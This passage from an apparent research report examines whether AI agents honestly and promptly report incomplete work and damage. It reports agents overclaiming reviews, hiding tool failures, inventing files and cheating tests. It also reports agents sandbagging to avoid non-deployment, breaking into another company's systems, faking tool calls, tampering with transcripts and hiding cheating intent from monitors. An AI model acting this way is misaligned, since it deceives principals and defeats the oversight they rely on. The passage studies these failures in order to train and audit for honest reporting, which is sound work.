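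The storage agent could do the same kind of harm. Suppose it checks only 1,500 of the 2,400 volumes for active use but reports that it checked them all. The principal has no reason to look at the other 900 until a service fails, and by then the recovery window may have closed.

The 67.9% is not an estimate of the rate in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and scattered the evidence because simpler collections didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also designed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have made the comparison between companies less fair.

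The prompt asked how the agent scoped its review, so an agent that left out the gap left a direct question partly unanswered. That is a reason to count omissions, even though experienced reviewers often skip irrelevant files and see no need to list them. Without the omissions, more than half of the incomplete reviews still contained a false claim.

### Handing the reading to other agents

Splitting a large review among subagents is an obvious remedy for unread files. In a separate experiment of 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate in half the runs and forbade delegation in the other half.

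| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that left a file unread | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews that misled | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| All reviews that misled | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation left the principal better off overall, because the agents found more defects and gave fewer misleading reports. But when a review still had a gap, they almost never disclosed it. This drop in disclosure came from the three Claude models, since the GPT models had already misled in more than nine out of ten incomplete reviews without delegation.

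This may be because the lead agent sees only a subagent's summary and passes it on. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". If a subagent skips 30 files, the lead agent may not find out unless it asks, so it should ask each subagent what it left out and pass the answer on to the principal.

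### Reports from ordinary coding sessions

Yang and colleagues checked reports that developers received in their own work. The reports came from SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to make public. The researchers drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that had a suitable one. After they removed reports that were out of scope or too unclear, 435 remained. One researcher compared each report's claims with the commands and results that preceded it, and another verified the judgements.

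In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim was false or went beyond the evidence, and 57 of those reports contained three or more such claims. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the figure is not a rate of falsehoods. Yang and colleagues also don't offer it as an estimate for all coding work, because SWE-chat covers early adopters with public code.

To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, they used a different sample. They started from 1,221 reporting problems that an earlier study had identified and kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted the problem. They could classify 339 claims from these cases:

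| Problem | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated what the work had achieved | 69.3% |
| Misreported a number, an action or the result of a check | 13.3% |
| Gave a wrong or unproven technical explanation | 12.4% |
| Credited work or information to the wrong source, file or version | 8.3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had two problems.

Most of these agents had done real work. One raised a service's default search limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. The page still requested only 100 results, so the new limit had no effect there. Someone who relied on that report might have concluded that the system had no serious faults beyond those shown.

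Only 13 of the 339 claims misstated whether or when an action had happened, or what it had changed. This is mildly encouraging for notices of consequential actions, since "I deleted invoices-eu" is a simple claim about an action. Claims like "nothing else uses this volume" and "the restoration worked" look riskier. But the sample can't establish this, because it contains only problems that a user noticed and an agent admitted, so it would miss a deletion that an agent never mentioned.

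Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to challenge a claim, and nine or more in about one case in ten. They expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in other sessions, although broken software probably caused some of the dissatisfaction by itself.

The 1,221 problems came from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. Inaccurate reporting by the agent played a part in 22.58% of these, or about 3,640 episodes. Because this percentage covers only episodes in which a developer objected, it can't be converted into the share of all agent reports that are inaccurate.

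In over a quarter of the reporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, often by claiming to have met a condition when it hadn't. This is worrying for a principal who has set limits on an agent's autonomy, because the report then reassures the principal about the point they cared about.

Tang and colleagues found that agents corrected themselves in only 2.99% of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, while 91.49% required a complaint from the developer. The study counts a problem only if the developer objected, so it probably understates self-correction, since agents that admitted a problem first would rarely be included. It also misses every false report that the developer believed.

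Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems became less frequent overall, but inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of them. A larger share of a smaller total may not mean more false reports, so this doesn't show that agents were becoming less honest. When Tang and colleagues analysed code-editor and command-line agents separately, the rise was not statistically significant in either group. Command-line agents had more reporting problems than code-editor agents, so part of the trend may reflect their growing use.

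Both studies use SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their 339 claims from problems that Tang and colleagues had labelled, so the two studies support each other less than their separate figures suggest. The random sample of 435 reports is better evidence of how often a principal receives an unreliable report.

### When the task is impossible

When a tool fails partway through a job, an agent can report the failure or cover it up. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 11 models with 200 tasks that agents could not complete as asked. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates it found are now mainly of historical interest.

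| Obstacle | What the agent failed to disclose | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files didn't work | That it hadn't read the file | 62.5% |
| The file didn't contain the necessary information | That the information was missing | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but one with a similar name wasn't | That it had used the other file | 53.6% |
| The agent had no download tool | That it hadn't downloaded the file | 72.1% |
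| The file didn't exist online | That it hadn't obtained the file | 60.7% |

When the file didn't exist, agents invented one and saved it on the user's computer in 45.0% of cases. Guo and colleagues counted an invented file as honest if the agent gave any hint that it was synthetic, so this figure includes only files that a user could have mistaken for a real one.

GPT-5's honesty depended on the kind of failure. It always disclosed the problem when the file didn't exist, but failed to disclose a missing download tool in 72.5% of cases. For the user, the two situations are nearly the same, because there is no file either way.

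Newer work suggests that the problem persists in later models. The case studies in *DecepEval* (2026) describe agents that correctly recognised that a tool had failed or a source was outdated, then reported a conclusion that conflicted with what they had recognised. They did this more often when the setting put pressure on them to do so, but such pressure is common in real work. In one aviation-safety task, after commitments and expected rewards had built up over a long job, the agent stood by a decision even though it had learned that its authorisation no longer held.

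An agent can also report a problem correctly but ignore it in its analysis. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 recent models industrial data to analyse. Some analyses were valid only if an earlier check succeeded, such as one that the measuring instrument was reliable. In 174 cases, the agent correctly reported that a check had failed but had still run an analysis that the failure ruled out.

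Running a forbidden analysis does no harm if the agent then disregards it, so quality-control experts reviewed a sample of the reports to see whether they relied on invalid evidence. They estimated that the reports did so at 47% of the points where the agent should have stopped (range 31% to 61%). An accurate warning elsewhere in the report won't much help a principal in a hurry, who may read only the recommendation.

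Asking agents to be honest reduces undisclosed failures, but many remain. When Guo and colleagues told three of their models not to guess and to report anything unusual, undisclosed failures fell from 64–83% to 25–50%. Dropping the requirement to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, also reduced them, from about 90% to 48–73%. Similarly, if a template for notices has no place for "I couldn't do this", the agent may fill in something else.

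### What the developers publish

AI companies publish system cards with new models to describe their own tests. According to Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In OverclaimBench, Fable 5 misled the reader in 40 of 100 runs. Both figures can be right, because a model that describes its code honestly may still exaggerate how many of 519 documents it has read.

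The same card also covers mistakes from everyday use inside Anthropic. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes the review of 886 real sessions, which identified six recurring failures, including skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Anthropic also scores false claims of completion in its Claude 5 cards, as Smyth and colleagues note, so at least one developer now explicitly tracks this problem.

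Newer models are not always more honest. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models because it more often follows system prompt instructions to lie. System prompts usually come from the company that built the product, so an agent with this weakness could mislead the employee or customer it is working for.

According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding work. OpenAI cautioned in a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. That caution also applies to the 4.6% figure. A principal should give most weight to a test that resembles their own work, since reviewing a long archive differs greatly from summarising one code change.

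### Do agents disclose damage?

An agent that exaggerates how thoroughly it reviewed something might still report a deletion promptly, or the reverse. The evidence on how agents report damage is weaker than the evidence on how they report finished work, and comes mainly from public complaints, a few experiments and individual incidents.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* classified 207 public reports in which an agent damaged or leaked files, or someone showed how it could. Where the reaction was known, 68% of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and 21% recognised the harm and apologised. The other 11% gave a false account, for example by making up steps for recovering the data. One agent erased a file and immediately afterwards said that no problems had occurred.

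Most users noticed the harm immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% stayed unaware. Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved data or secrets that nobody could fully recover.

These figures probably make agents look worse than they are, because users have little reason to post a complaint about an agent that deletes a file, reports it at once and restores it. Many of the agents that carried on may also have lacked information about what they had done, since a command's output often doesn't show which files it changed.

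Zhao and colleagues show how such ignorance produces false reports without intent to deceive. They added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the agent's search returned only the second customer, 13 older models altered the wrong account or charged its payment method in 23.2% of conversations. In about four-fifths of those, the agent expressed no doubt about the account before acting. Two of the newest models made the same mistake in about a fifth of conversations.

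An agent in that position can sincerely write "I have cancelled your order" after cancelling someone else's. Preventing this would take a better search rather than a more honest agent. When the search listed both customers, the rate at which agents changed the wrong account without expressing doubt fell from 9.3% to 0.9%, averaged over both listing sequences. Giving the customer exact order details might also expose the mistake, but it can reveal another person's data. With the faulty search, agents revealed such data in 92.7% of the conversations in which the wrong customer came first.

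Zhao and colleagues tested disclosure directly and found that most models often didn't mention the doubt. But they tested only older models and actions that the user could still reverse, so their results don't show what a current model does after it has destroyed something.

Some agents have disclosed serious damage without being asked. In July 2026, a developer connected Claude Opus 5 to the live database of a personal website and let it run commands on its own. Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026) retells the incident from the developer's Reddit post. The agent used a Prisma command that needs a "shadow" database, a scratch copy that the tool wipes before it starts, but gave it the address of the live database.

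The command reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and nearly 130 descriptions of software tools. Two tables vanished because the old instructions for rebuilding the database didn't include them.

A few minutes later, instead of another routine progress message, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for possible damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed, that the agent was to blame, and that it had to tell them immediately. Backups and other sources held most of the data, but the developer still had to rebuild part of the site.

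This is close to the military practice of sending a quick report before a full one. The agent stopped work, and the developer learned of the loss from the agent rather than from a visitor to the site. The agent's first message could have been more useful if it had named the database, since the developer could have started looking for backups while the agent checked.

The same model, Opus 5, falsely claimed a full review in 36 of its 100 OverclaimBench runs. The difference may be that an empty database soon produces errors that an agent has to explain, whereas an unread file produces none. If so, agents will tend to disclose damage that interrupts their work but miss other damage, such as the deletion of a volume that another team uses once a month.

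The frank messages about this database in July 2026 and the 48,218 deleted files that September don't show how often agents confess. Both incidents probably reached the press partly because the confessions made good headlines. In the case of the PocketOS deletion in April, Crane mentions no message from the agent until he asked for one. A better test would have an agent cause damage that it could detect, then record whether it told the principal and how many minutes that took. None of the figures above includes this delay. In the storage example, a confession at minute 5 would save the volume and one at minute 25 would not, but a test that scored only honesty would rate them the same.

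## How could prompt and honest reporting be trained?

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. An agent attempts a task many times, a grader (a program or another model) gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more common. If concealing a failure gets a higher reward than admitting it, training makes the agent more likely to conceal failures, even if its written instructions require honesty.

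### When hiding a failure pays

Suppose an agent has failed at part of a task. Admitting the failure costs it L in reward. Hiding it costs nothing unless the grader notices, which happens with probability q, and then it costs P. On average, hiding pays whenever

L > q × P.

Suppose admitting a failure lowers the agent's score by L = 0.3, the grader notices a hidden failure with probability q = 0.1, and a hidden failure it notices lowers the score by P = 1. Hiding a failure then lowers the score by 0.1 on average, which is 0.2 less than admitting it. Over thousands of attempts, reports that leave out failures score higher on average, so training reinforces them even if the agent never plans to hide anything.

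To reverse the inequality, the developer could catch more than 30% of hidden failures, raise the penalty above 3, or reduce the agent's loss from admitting a failure to below 0.1. Raising the penalty takes the least work, but it can backfire. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) models an agent that can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat covertly or report that it can't do the task. In this model, penalising detected cheating restores honest work on tasks the agent expects to solve. On other tasks, it can move the agent from open to covert cheating, which the grader catches less often. A larger penalty makes that switch more attractive and also punishes honest agents more when the grader wrongly accuses them.

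Hochberg finds two better options. The developer can make sure cheating earns no reward, for example by repairing the test that the agent exploited, or can reward honest reports that a task is impossible. In Hochberg's simulations, rewarding these reports from the start usually worked, but introducing the reward together with the penalty often didn't. These results come from a mathematical model, and nobody has tested them in training a real language model.

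In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, while looking for answers to tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI has since been expanding its graders so that they also reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

### Graders that reward finished-looking work

A grader is right to give half-finished work a lower score, but when two agents leave the same work unfinished, the one that admits it should not score lower than the one that doesn't.

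This easily happens when work is hard to check. A grader that can't tell whether an agent read all 519 documents must rely mostly on the agent's report. It then has a reason to deduct marks if the agent admits that it read only 400, but not if the agent claims to have read them all. The same weakness in the grader therefore raises L and lowers q, which may help explain why four-fifths of the incomplete reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied misled the reader.

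Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively blames poor grading of such tasks for "apparent-success-seeking", an agent's habit of making its work look good at the expense of doing it well. In the author's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, a model that had skipped part of a job would usually admit it immediately when asked whether it had followed all the instructions. Agents are sometimes rewarded outright for cheating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that had to recreate a program but exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer, and received a positive reward for completing the task.

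Experimental evidence suggests that models act on what they believe graders want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and a second copy on invented documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

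| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader much more closely than the early one. This is partly encouraging, since the late version broke few promises when it believed honesty earned the reward. But an agent that is honest for the reward may stop being honest when it believes nobody is grading it.

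### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to make admissions free. It works in five steps:

1. The model does the task and gives its main answer, which a grader scores as usual for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks the model for a confession, a separate report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions and constraints the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether it satisfied each one, and describes any doubts or difficult judgement calls.
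4. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, checking whether the list is complete, the assessment accurate and the doubts included.
5. Training applies this second score only to the confession. The reward for the main answer stays the same, whatever the model confesses.

L is zero because of the fifth step. A model that cheated on a test and got full marks keeps those marks after confessing, and it earns a separate reward for the confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare this to an anonymous tip line that lets people turn themselves in and keep what they gained.

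The model keeps its task reward even when it confesses to cheating, because deducting the reward would raise L above zero again and give the model a reason to keep quiet. The developer can still use confessions to find and repair faulty tests, so that the same trick earns nothing in later training. Even this isn't entirely safe, because repairing only the faults that models reveal leaves the others to be exploited.

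A fallible grader also scores the confession, so a model might learn to deceive that grader too. Barak and colleagues argue that confessing honestly is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the grader. Cheating then earns more reward on the task. In the confession, a lie might again work half the time, but the model can prove a true admission by pointing to the line of code where it cheated. If the grader accepts such admissions more than half the time, admitting the cheating earns more reward than denying it.

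OpenAI tested this argument with a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to add "(12)" to sentences that didn't have twelve words, and the judge accepted the false count more and more often. The same judge graded the model's confessions, but these became more accurate during training, until they reported nearly all its failures.

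### How well confessions worked

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. As OpenAI words it, this is the chance of both happening, not the share of violations that went unconfessed. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, 4.4% would mean that it left about one violation in five unconfessed.

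Almost all the missed admissions came from genuine confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions would therefore help least in cases like PocketOS, if the agent believed at the time that its deletion would affect only the staging environment. It could confess that it hadn't checked, but it wouldn't know that it had deleted live data.

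Barak and colleagues found that, after a newer round of training, confessions had improved on most tests but seemed to have got worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. The model had read that its developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the missed cases, it admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say it had done so to stay below the limit. The omission matters because someone who knew the answers were deliberately wrong would stop trusting the agent with the job, rather than just correct them.

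OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used the method only in small-scale training. Other researchers have found that a little honesty training can have a large effect. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been right. The trained model also became far more likely to admit, when asked, that it had been pursuing a hidden objective in a long task, though it was no less likely to pursue one.

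### Reports that nobody requests

A confession comes after the answer, and only if the system requests it. Even a perfectly honest confession from the storage agent would arrive no sooner than the work report, too late to save most of the volumes. The software could instead request a confession every 20 minutes, as often as the agent sends a digest. That would be a new use of the method, and it would work only if the developer chose an interval short enough for every kind of action the agent might take.

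Current models can be very honest when asked and still volunteer almost nothing. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. The models cheated 55 times, always by writing code to satisfy one particular test. Before Ghosh asked for a final report, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had mentioned this in none of their 52 cases, and Haiku 5.5 in two of its three. When asked for the report, the models disclosed it in all 55 cases.

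The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because each session ended as soon as a solution passed, and Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text while they worked. But a principal whose software didn't request a report would have learned nothing. These models already told the truth when asked, so training would have to teach them to report without being asked.

Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) took a step towards this in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* by training agents to call a reporting tool at the moment of misconduct. A tool call also has a timestamp, which a grader can compare with the recovery window.

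### Rewarding reports that arrive in time

Most of the actions a principal wants to hear about aren't misconduct. An agent may delete a volume exactly as the clean-up rule requires, and the principal may still need to know within 20 minutes. To teach agents to report such actions, a developer could build simulated jobs in which some routine actions have hidden consequences. For example, a volume that looks unused might belong to a monthly payroll run, or a folder might contain a link to live files. The simulator would record what each command affected and when the recovery window closed, so the grader wouldn't have to rely on the agent's account.

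Researchers have tried rewards for good timing in a related setting. *ProActor* (Ding, He and colleagues, 2026) trained an assistant that follows conversations, such as those between loan officers and their clients, and prepares the software actions the speakers will need. A second model first read each conversation, including what happened later, and marked the window of turns in which each action would be appropriate. In one version of the reward, the assistant earned points for choosing the right action and a small bonus for acting before the window closed. It lost a smaller amount for actions outside any window.

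The training improved the assistant's timing, and it chose actions about as well as leading systems. Ding and colleagues marked windows of time because several moments may be equally good, and a model trained to copy one exact moment is penalized for choosing the others. They also scored each turn separately, since an average score for a whole conversation did little to show the assistant which actions had helped.

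A similar scheme for notices might look like this, with illustrative numbers:

| What the agent does | Reward | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a planted event accurately while the principal can still undo it | +1 | Only for scheduling actions, by Ding and colleagues |
| Reports it accurately but too late | +0.3 | Proposal |
| Doesn't report it | 0 | Proposal |
| Sends an urgent alert that nobody needed | −0.1 | Only for scheduling actions, by Ding and colleagues |
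| Makes a false statement about it | −1 | A separate reward for honesty, by OpenAI |

In the storage example, a notice earns the full reward only if the agent sends it within 20 minutes of the deletion. A later report must still earn some reward, because otherwise an agent that discovers its mistake after 25 minutes would gain nothing by reporting it.

The agent should also lose reward for the damage itself, by the same amount whether or not it reports it. This is possible here because the simulator records what happened. The loss has to be larger than the reward for reporting, or the agent could gain reward by deleting useful volumes and promptly reporting it. If the agent loses 2 for a bad deletion, it gets −1 in total if it reports the deletion in time and −2 if it stays silent.

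The penalty for needless alerts determines how sure the agent must be before it interrupts. Compared with silence, an alert is worth sending if its chance of being needed, p, satisfies

p × 1 > (1 − p) × 0.1,

which means any chance above about 9%. With no penalty, the agent would send an alert about everything. With a penalty of 1, it would wait until the chance exceeded 50%. The reasoning is the same as for the escalation threshold. A deletion with a 5% chance of being wrong would go into the next digest, and one with a 20% chance would justify an urgent message.

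A developer could set the penalty from the value of the principal's time. To study the trade-off between results and interruptions, Zhang and colleagues define an agent's utility as

U = R − λA,

where R is the task reward, A is the cost in attention, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that cost. A surgeon and an on-call engineer would have very different values of λ. Whatever values the developer chooses should also apply once the agent is in use. *PRISM* (2026) does this for an assistant that decides when to offer help, using the same relative costs of false alarms and missed opportunities in training as in operation.

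The simulated jobs should also vary. If every recovery window lasted an hour, the agent might learn to send a report every 20 minutes. Some windows should last two days and others two minutes, so that the agent learns when it has to ask before acting. Each job also needs a nearly identical version in which the same command is harmless, as in the paired tasks of the AgentAbstain benchmark. Without these harmless versions, an agent could earn most of the reward by raising the alarm at every deletion.

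This combination of existing methods is untested. None of the systems above learned to report a consequential action before its recovery window closed.

### Too many reports

Paying for honest reports can produce too many of them. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained small models to judge whether a Python function was correct. The answer "correct" always earned a reward b, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. If a share p of the model's inputs worked, honesty about bugs should survive when

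p × r > b.

For the two code models, p was a little over 0.7 before this training, so an honest bug report had to earn about 1.4 times the reward of an unchecked "correct". No model trained above this threshold ended up calling nearly every buggy program correct. In some runs slightly below it, the models also stayed honest, because their bug-finding improved fast enough to make honesty the better-rewarded choice.

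There was also an upper limit. When p × r was twice b, the models recognised correct programs about as often as before, but when it was three times b, they called roughly half of the correct programs buggy, even though a false bug report never earned anything. The strong incentive to call faulty programs buggy had also affected how they judged correct ones. For the storage agent, this suggests that withholding the reward from needless alerts may not be enough to prevent them. The developer should also measure how often the agent sends alerts about harmless deletions, and lower the reward for alerts if that rate starts to rise.

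Reports that a task is impossible need checking too. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for finishing a task, minus 0.2 for the effort. If it also gets 1 for reporting that the task can't be done, and nobody checks the report, it does better by giving up. In Hochberg's model, a developer who gives no reward for reports found to be false must check more than 20% of all impossibility reports to make honest work on a solvable task the better choice. If the effort penalty were 0.5, the developer would have to check more than half. The incentive to give up is therefore strongest on the tasks that take the most effort.

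### Honest-sounding phrases

An agent can also learn to sound candid without telling the principal anything useful. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model trained to simulate software environments learned to add assurances of success. These assurances raised its scores from the model judging it but didn't make it more accurate. An agent trained to confess could learn the opposite habit and end every report with a warning that applies to almost any job, such as "some of these actions may need review".

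Rewarding reports only for containing no false claims makes this worse, because the safest report then makes almost no claims. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places but had missed one, a chart button. A good correction would list the six places that worked and the one that didn't. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error, but the developer would no longer know about the six.

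To train accurate reporting, Yang and colleagues propose giving a grader three reports on the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate, and one hedged so heavily that it hides real progress. All three should get the same score for the task, but only the accurate one should get a high score for reporting. This proposal remains untested. For a deletion notice, the grader could give credit for details such as the volume's name and the deadline for restoring it, but not for apologies. If the grader is an automatic detector of false claims, the agent may learn to exploit the detector's errors.

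### Keeping reasoning traces out of the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. These reasoning traces can show that an agent knew a test had failed when it reported success. If training penalises reports that contradict the trace, an agent can avoid the penalty either by correcting the report or by leaving the awkward fact out of its reasoning.

Hochberg describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a reasoning model whenever a second model caught it cheating. After long training, the model still cheated but no longer revealed its intention to cheat. OpenAI cites this kind of risk as its reason for not changing rewards when its misalignment monitors flag an attempt.

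It is safer to score reports against the execution record and use the traces only for investigation. This gives up some useful feedback, because the record shows what an agent did but not what it believed. Confessions can provide some of that feedback. They worked even when the model wrote no reasoning before its answer, and training a model to confess puts no direct pressure on the trace. But Barak and colleagues point out that a trace may reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about, while a confession mostly covers the questions it was designed for.

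### Does the training carry over to new situations?

An agent that has learned to report deleted volumes may not report a duplicate payment. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic studied this kind of failure in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the models could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

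Training on about 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptation in similar dilemmas reduced misconduct on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on near-copies of the test did not reduce misconduct in Anthropic's separate automated audits, so it mainly made the test less informative.

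A very different set of examples worked better. In these, a user facing a dilemma asked Claude for advice, and Claude gave a considered answer based on its constitution. The examples contained no tools and no incentive for the model itself to misbehave, but they matched the best result on the test with about a twenty-eighth of the data and produced the best overall score in the audits. The results depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%.

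In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Making ordinary safety conversations more varied by adding descriptions of tools also improved results on the dilemmas, even though the model didn't need to use the tools.

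These experiments didn't measure how promptly an agent reports, but they suggest that simulated deletions shouldn't be the only training material. A developer could add conversations in which an employee has sent a payment to the wrong supplier and asks whether to tell the manager now or after finding out what went wrong. A good answer would explain that the bank may be able to stop the payment this morning but not this afternoon. An agent that has learned this reason for reporting promptly could apply it to actions its training never covered.

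Explanations can't make up for bad rewards, though. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward it. If L is still greater than q × P in those tasks, later training could undo what the model learned from the conversations.

To test whether a lesson carries over, the developer should keep some types of action out of training. An agent could train on deletions and then face planted mistakes in payments and emails. If it reports a bad deletion within seconds but mentions a duplicate payment only in its work report two hours later, it has learned a rule about deletions rather than why its principal needs to hear about mistakes in time.

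## How can anyone check that an agent reports what it should?

An auditor has to know when a duplicate payment went out to check whether the agent reported it in time, or at all. If the agent is the only source of that information, it passes the audit when it never mentions the payment. The auditor therefore needs an execution record that the agent can't write or edit.

### Who writes the record

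Most systems rely on the harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools, to write the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

Such records can have gaps even when nobody is cheating. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the whole reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This and a similar kind of rejection left tool calls out of the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, and nothing in those records showed that anything was missing.

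Some agents have also falsified records deliberately. In the Hugging Face break-in, agents that expected a grader to inspect their transcripts tried out ways to tamper with them. Smyth and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of fake tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues took a harness that used a hash chain and made it leave out a reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 records passed the chain's check, because they were already false when the harness wrote them and nobody had changed them since. A second log, which a separate process kept outside the harness, exposed all 28.

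Careful reading cannot replace that second log. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, Claude Sonnet 5 detected 49% of the changes and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals, while a human panel detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%. On a later set of records, a mechanical comparison with the outside log detected 64 of 66 changes and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records.

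For the storage agent, the host can keep the outside log because it carries out every deletion. The company's mail server can log the agent's notices.

### When a log exists but doesn't answer the question

Even a genuine log may lack what an auditor needs. In *DEMM-Bench*, Solozobov (2026) tested this with 64 synthetic cases covering eight kinds of record. The test in each case is whether the records are sufficient to answer a question about one decision, such as who authorised it or which policy applied. Only eight cases have complete records. In the others, Solozobov removed an item such as the approval or the policy, or made the records disagree about who had acted.

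| How the check decides that the records are sufficient | Cases it wrongly accepted, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| A trace of the agent's actions exists | 48 (75%) |
| The records have a valid format | 48 (75%) |
| A signed or chained ledger entry exists | 32 (50%) |
| Four types of governance document are all present | 0 |
| The records pass a validator made for their type | 0 |
| A scorer finds every necessary fact | 0 |

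The last three checks also accepted all eight complete cases, so they didn't avoid wrong acceptances simply by rejecting everything. The scorer in the last row has to judge each fact separately, and it was right only 56.25% of the time. It did worst, at 25%, on what the agent had requested, been allowed to do and actually done, which are the facts an audit of deletions depends on most. These results show that an auditor needs to do more than confirm that a log exists, but they don't measure how often real logs are inadequate, because the cases are artificial and their labels come from Solozobov's own rules.

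A host's log might record that the agent deleted volume 1187 at 14:00. To decide whether the agent should have reported this, an auditor also needs to know which services were using the volume. Deleting the volume may erase that information, so the host has to save it first.

A log can also fail to show who acted. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an example in which a mail gateway shows four emails from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its normal route, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao would call that email "undecidable" and have the auditor name the missing record, such as an identifier for the program that sent it.

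### Five measures

An auditor with a sufficient record can measure five things. The results here are for an imaginary agent that caused 300 reportable events during an audit.

| Measure | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events reported | Reportable events the agent reported ÷ reportable events that happened | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Warranted alerts | Alerts about reportable events ÷ all alerts | 285 of 380 (75%) |
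| Delay | Time the agent sent the notice − time the action took effect | 20 minutes or less for 270 of 300 (90%) |
| Claim accuracy | Claims the record supports ÷ all checkable claims | 1,425 of 1,500 (95%) |
| Reader decisions | Correct decisions from the notice alone ÷ all decisions tested | 80% |

An agent can improve on one measure by doing worse on another. If it sends an alert about every deletion, it reports all the reportable ones, but few of its alerts are warranted. If it makes only vague claims, they may all be accurate, but readers can't use them to decide anything. Average delay is also misleading if it leaves out unreported events, because the agent could lower its average by never reporting events it would otherwise have reported late. A better measure is the share of all reportable events that the agent reported before the deadline.

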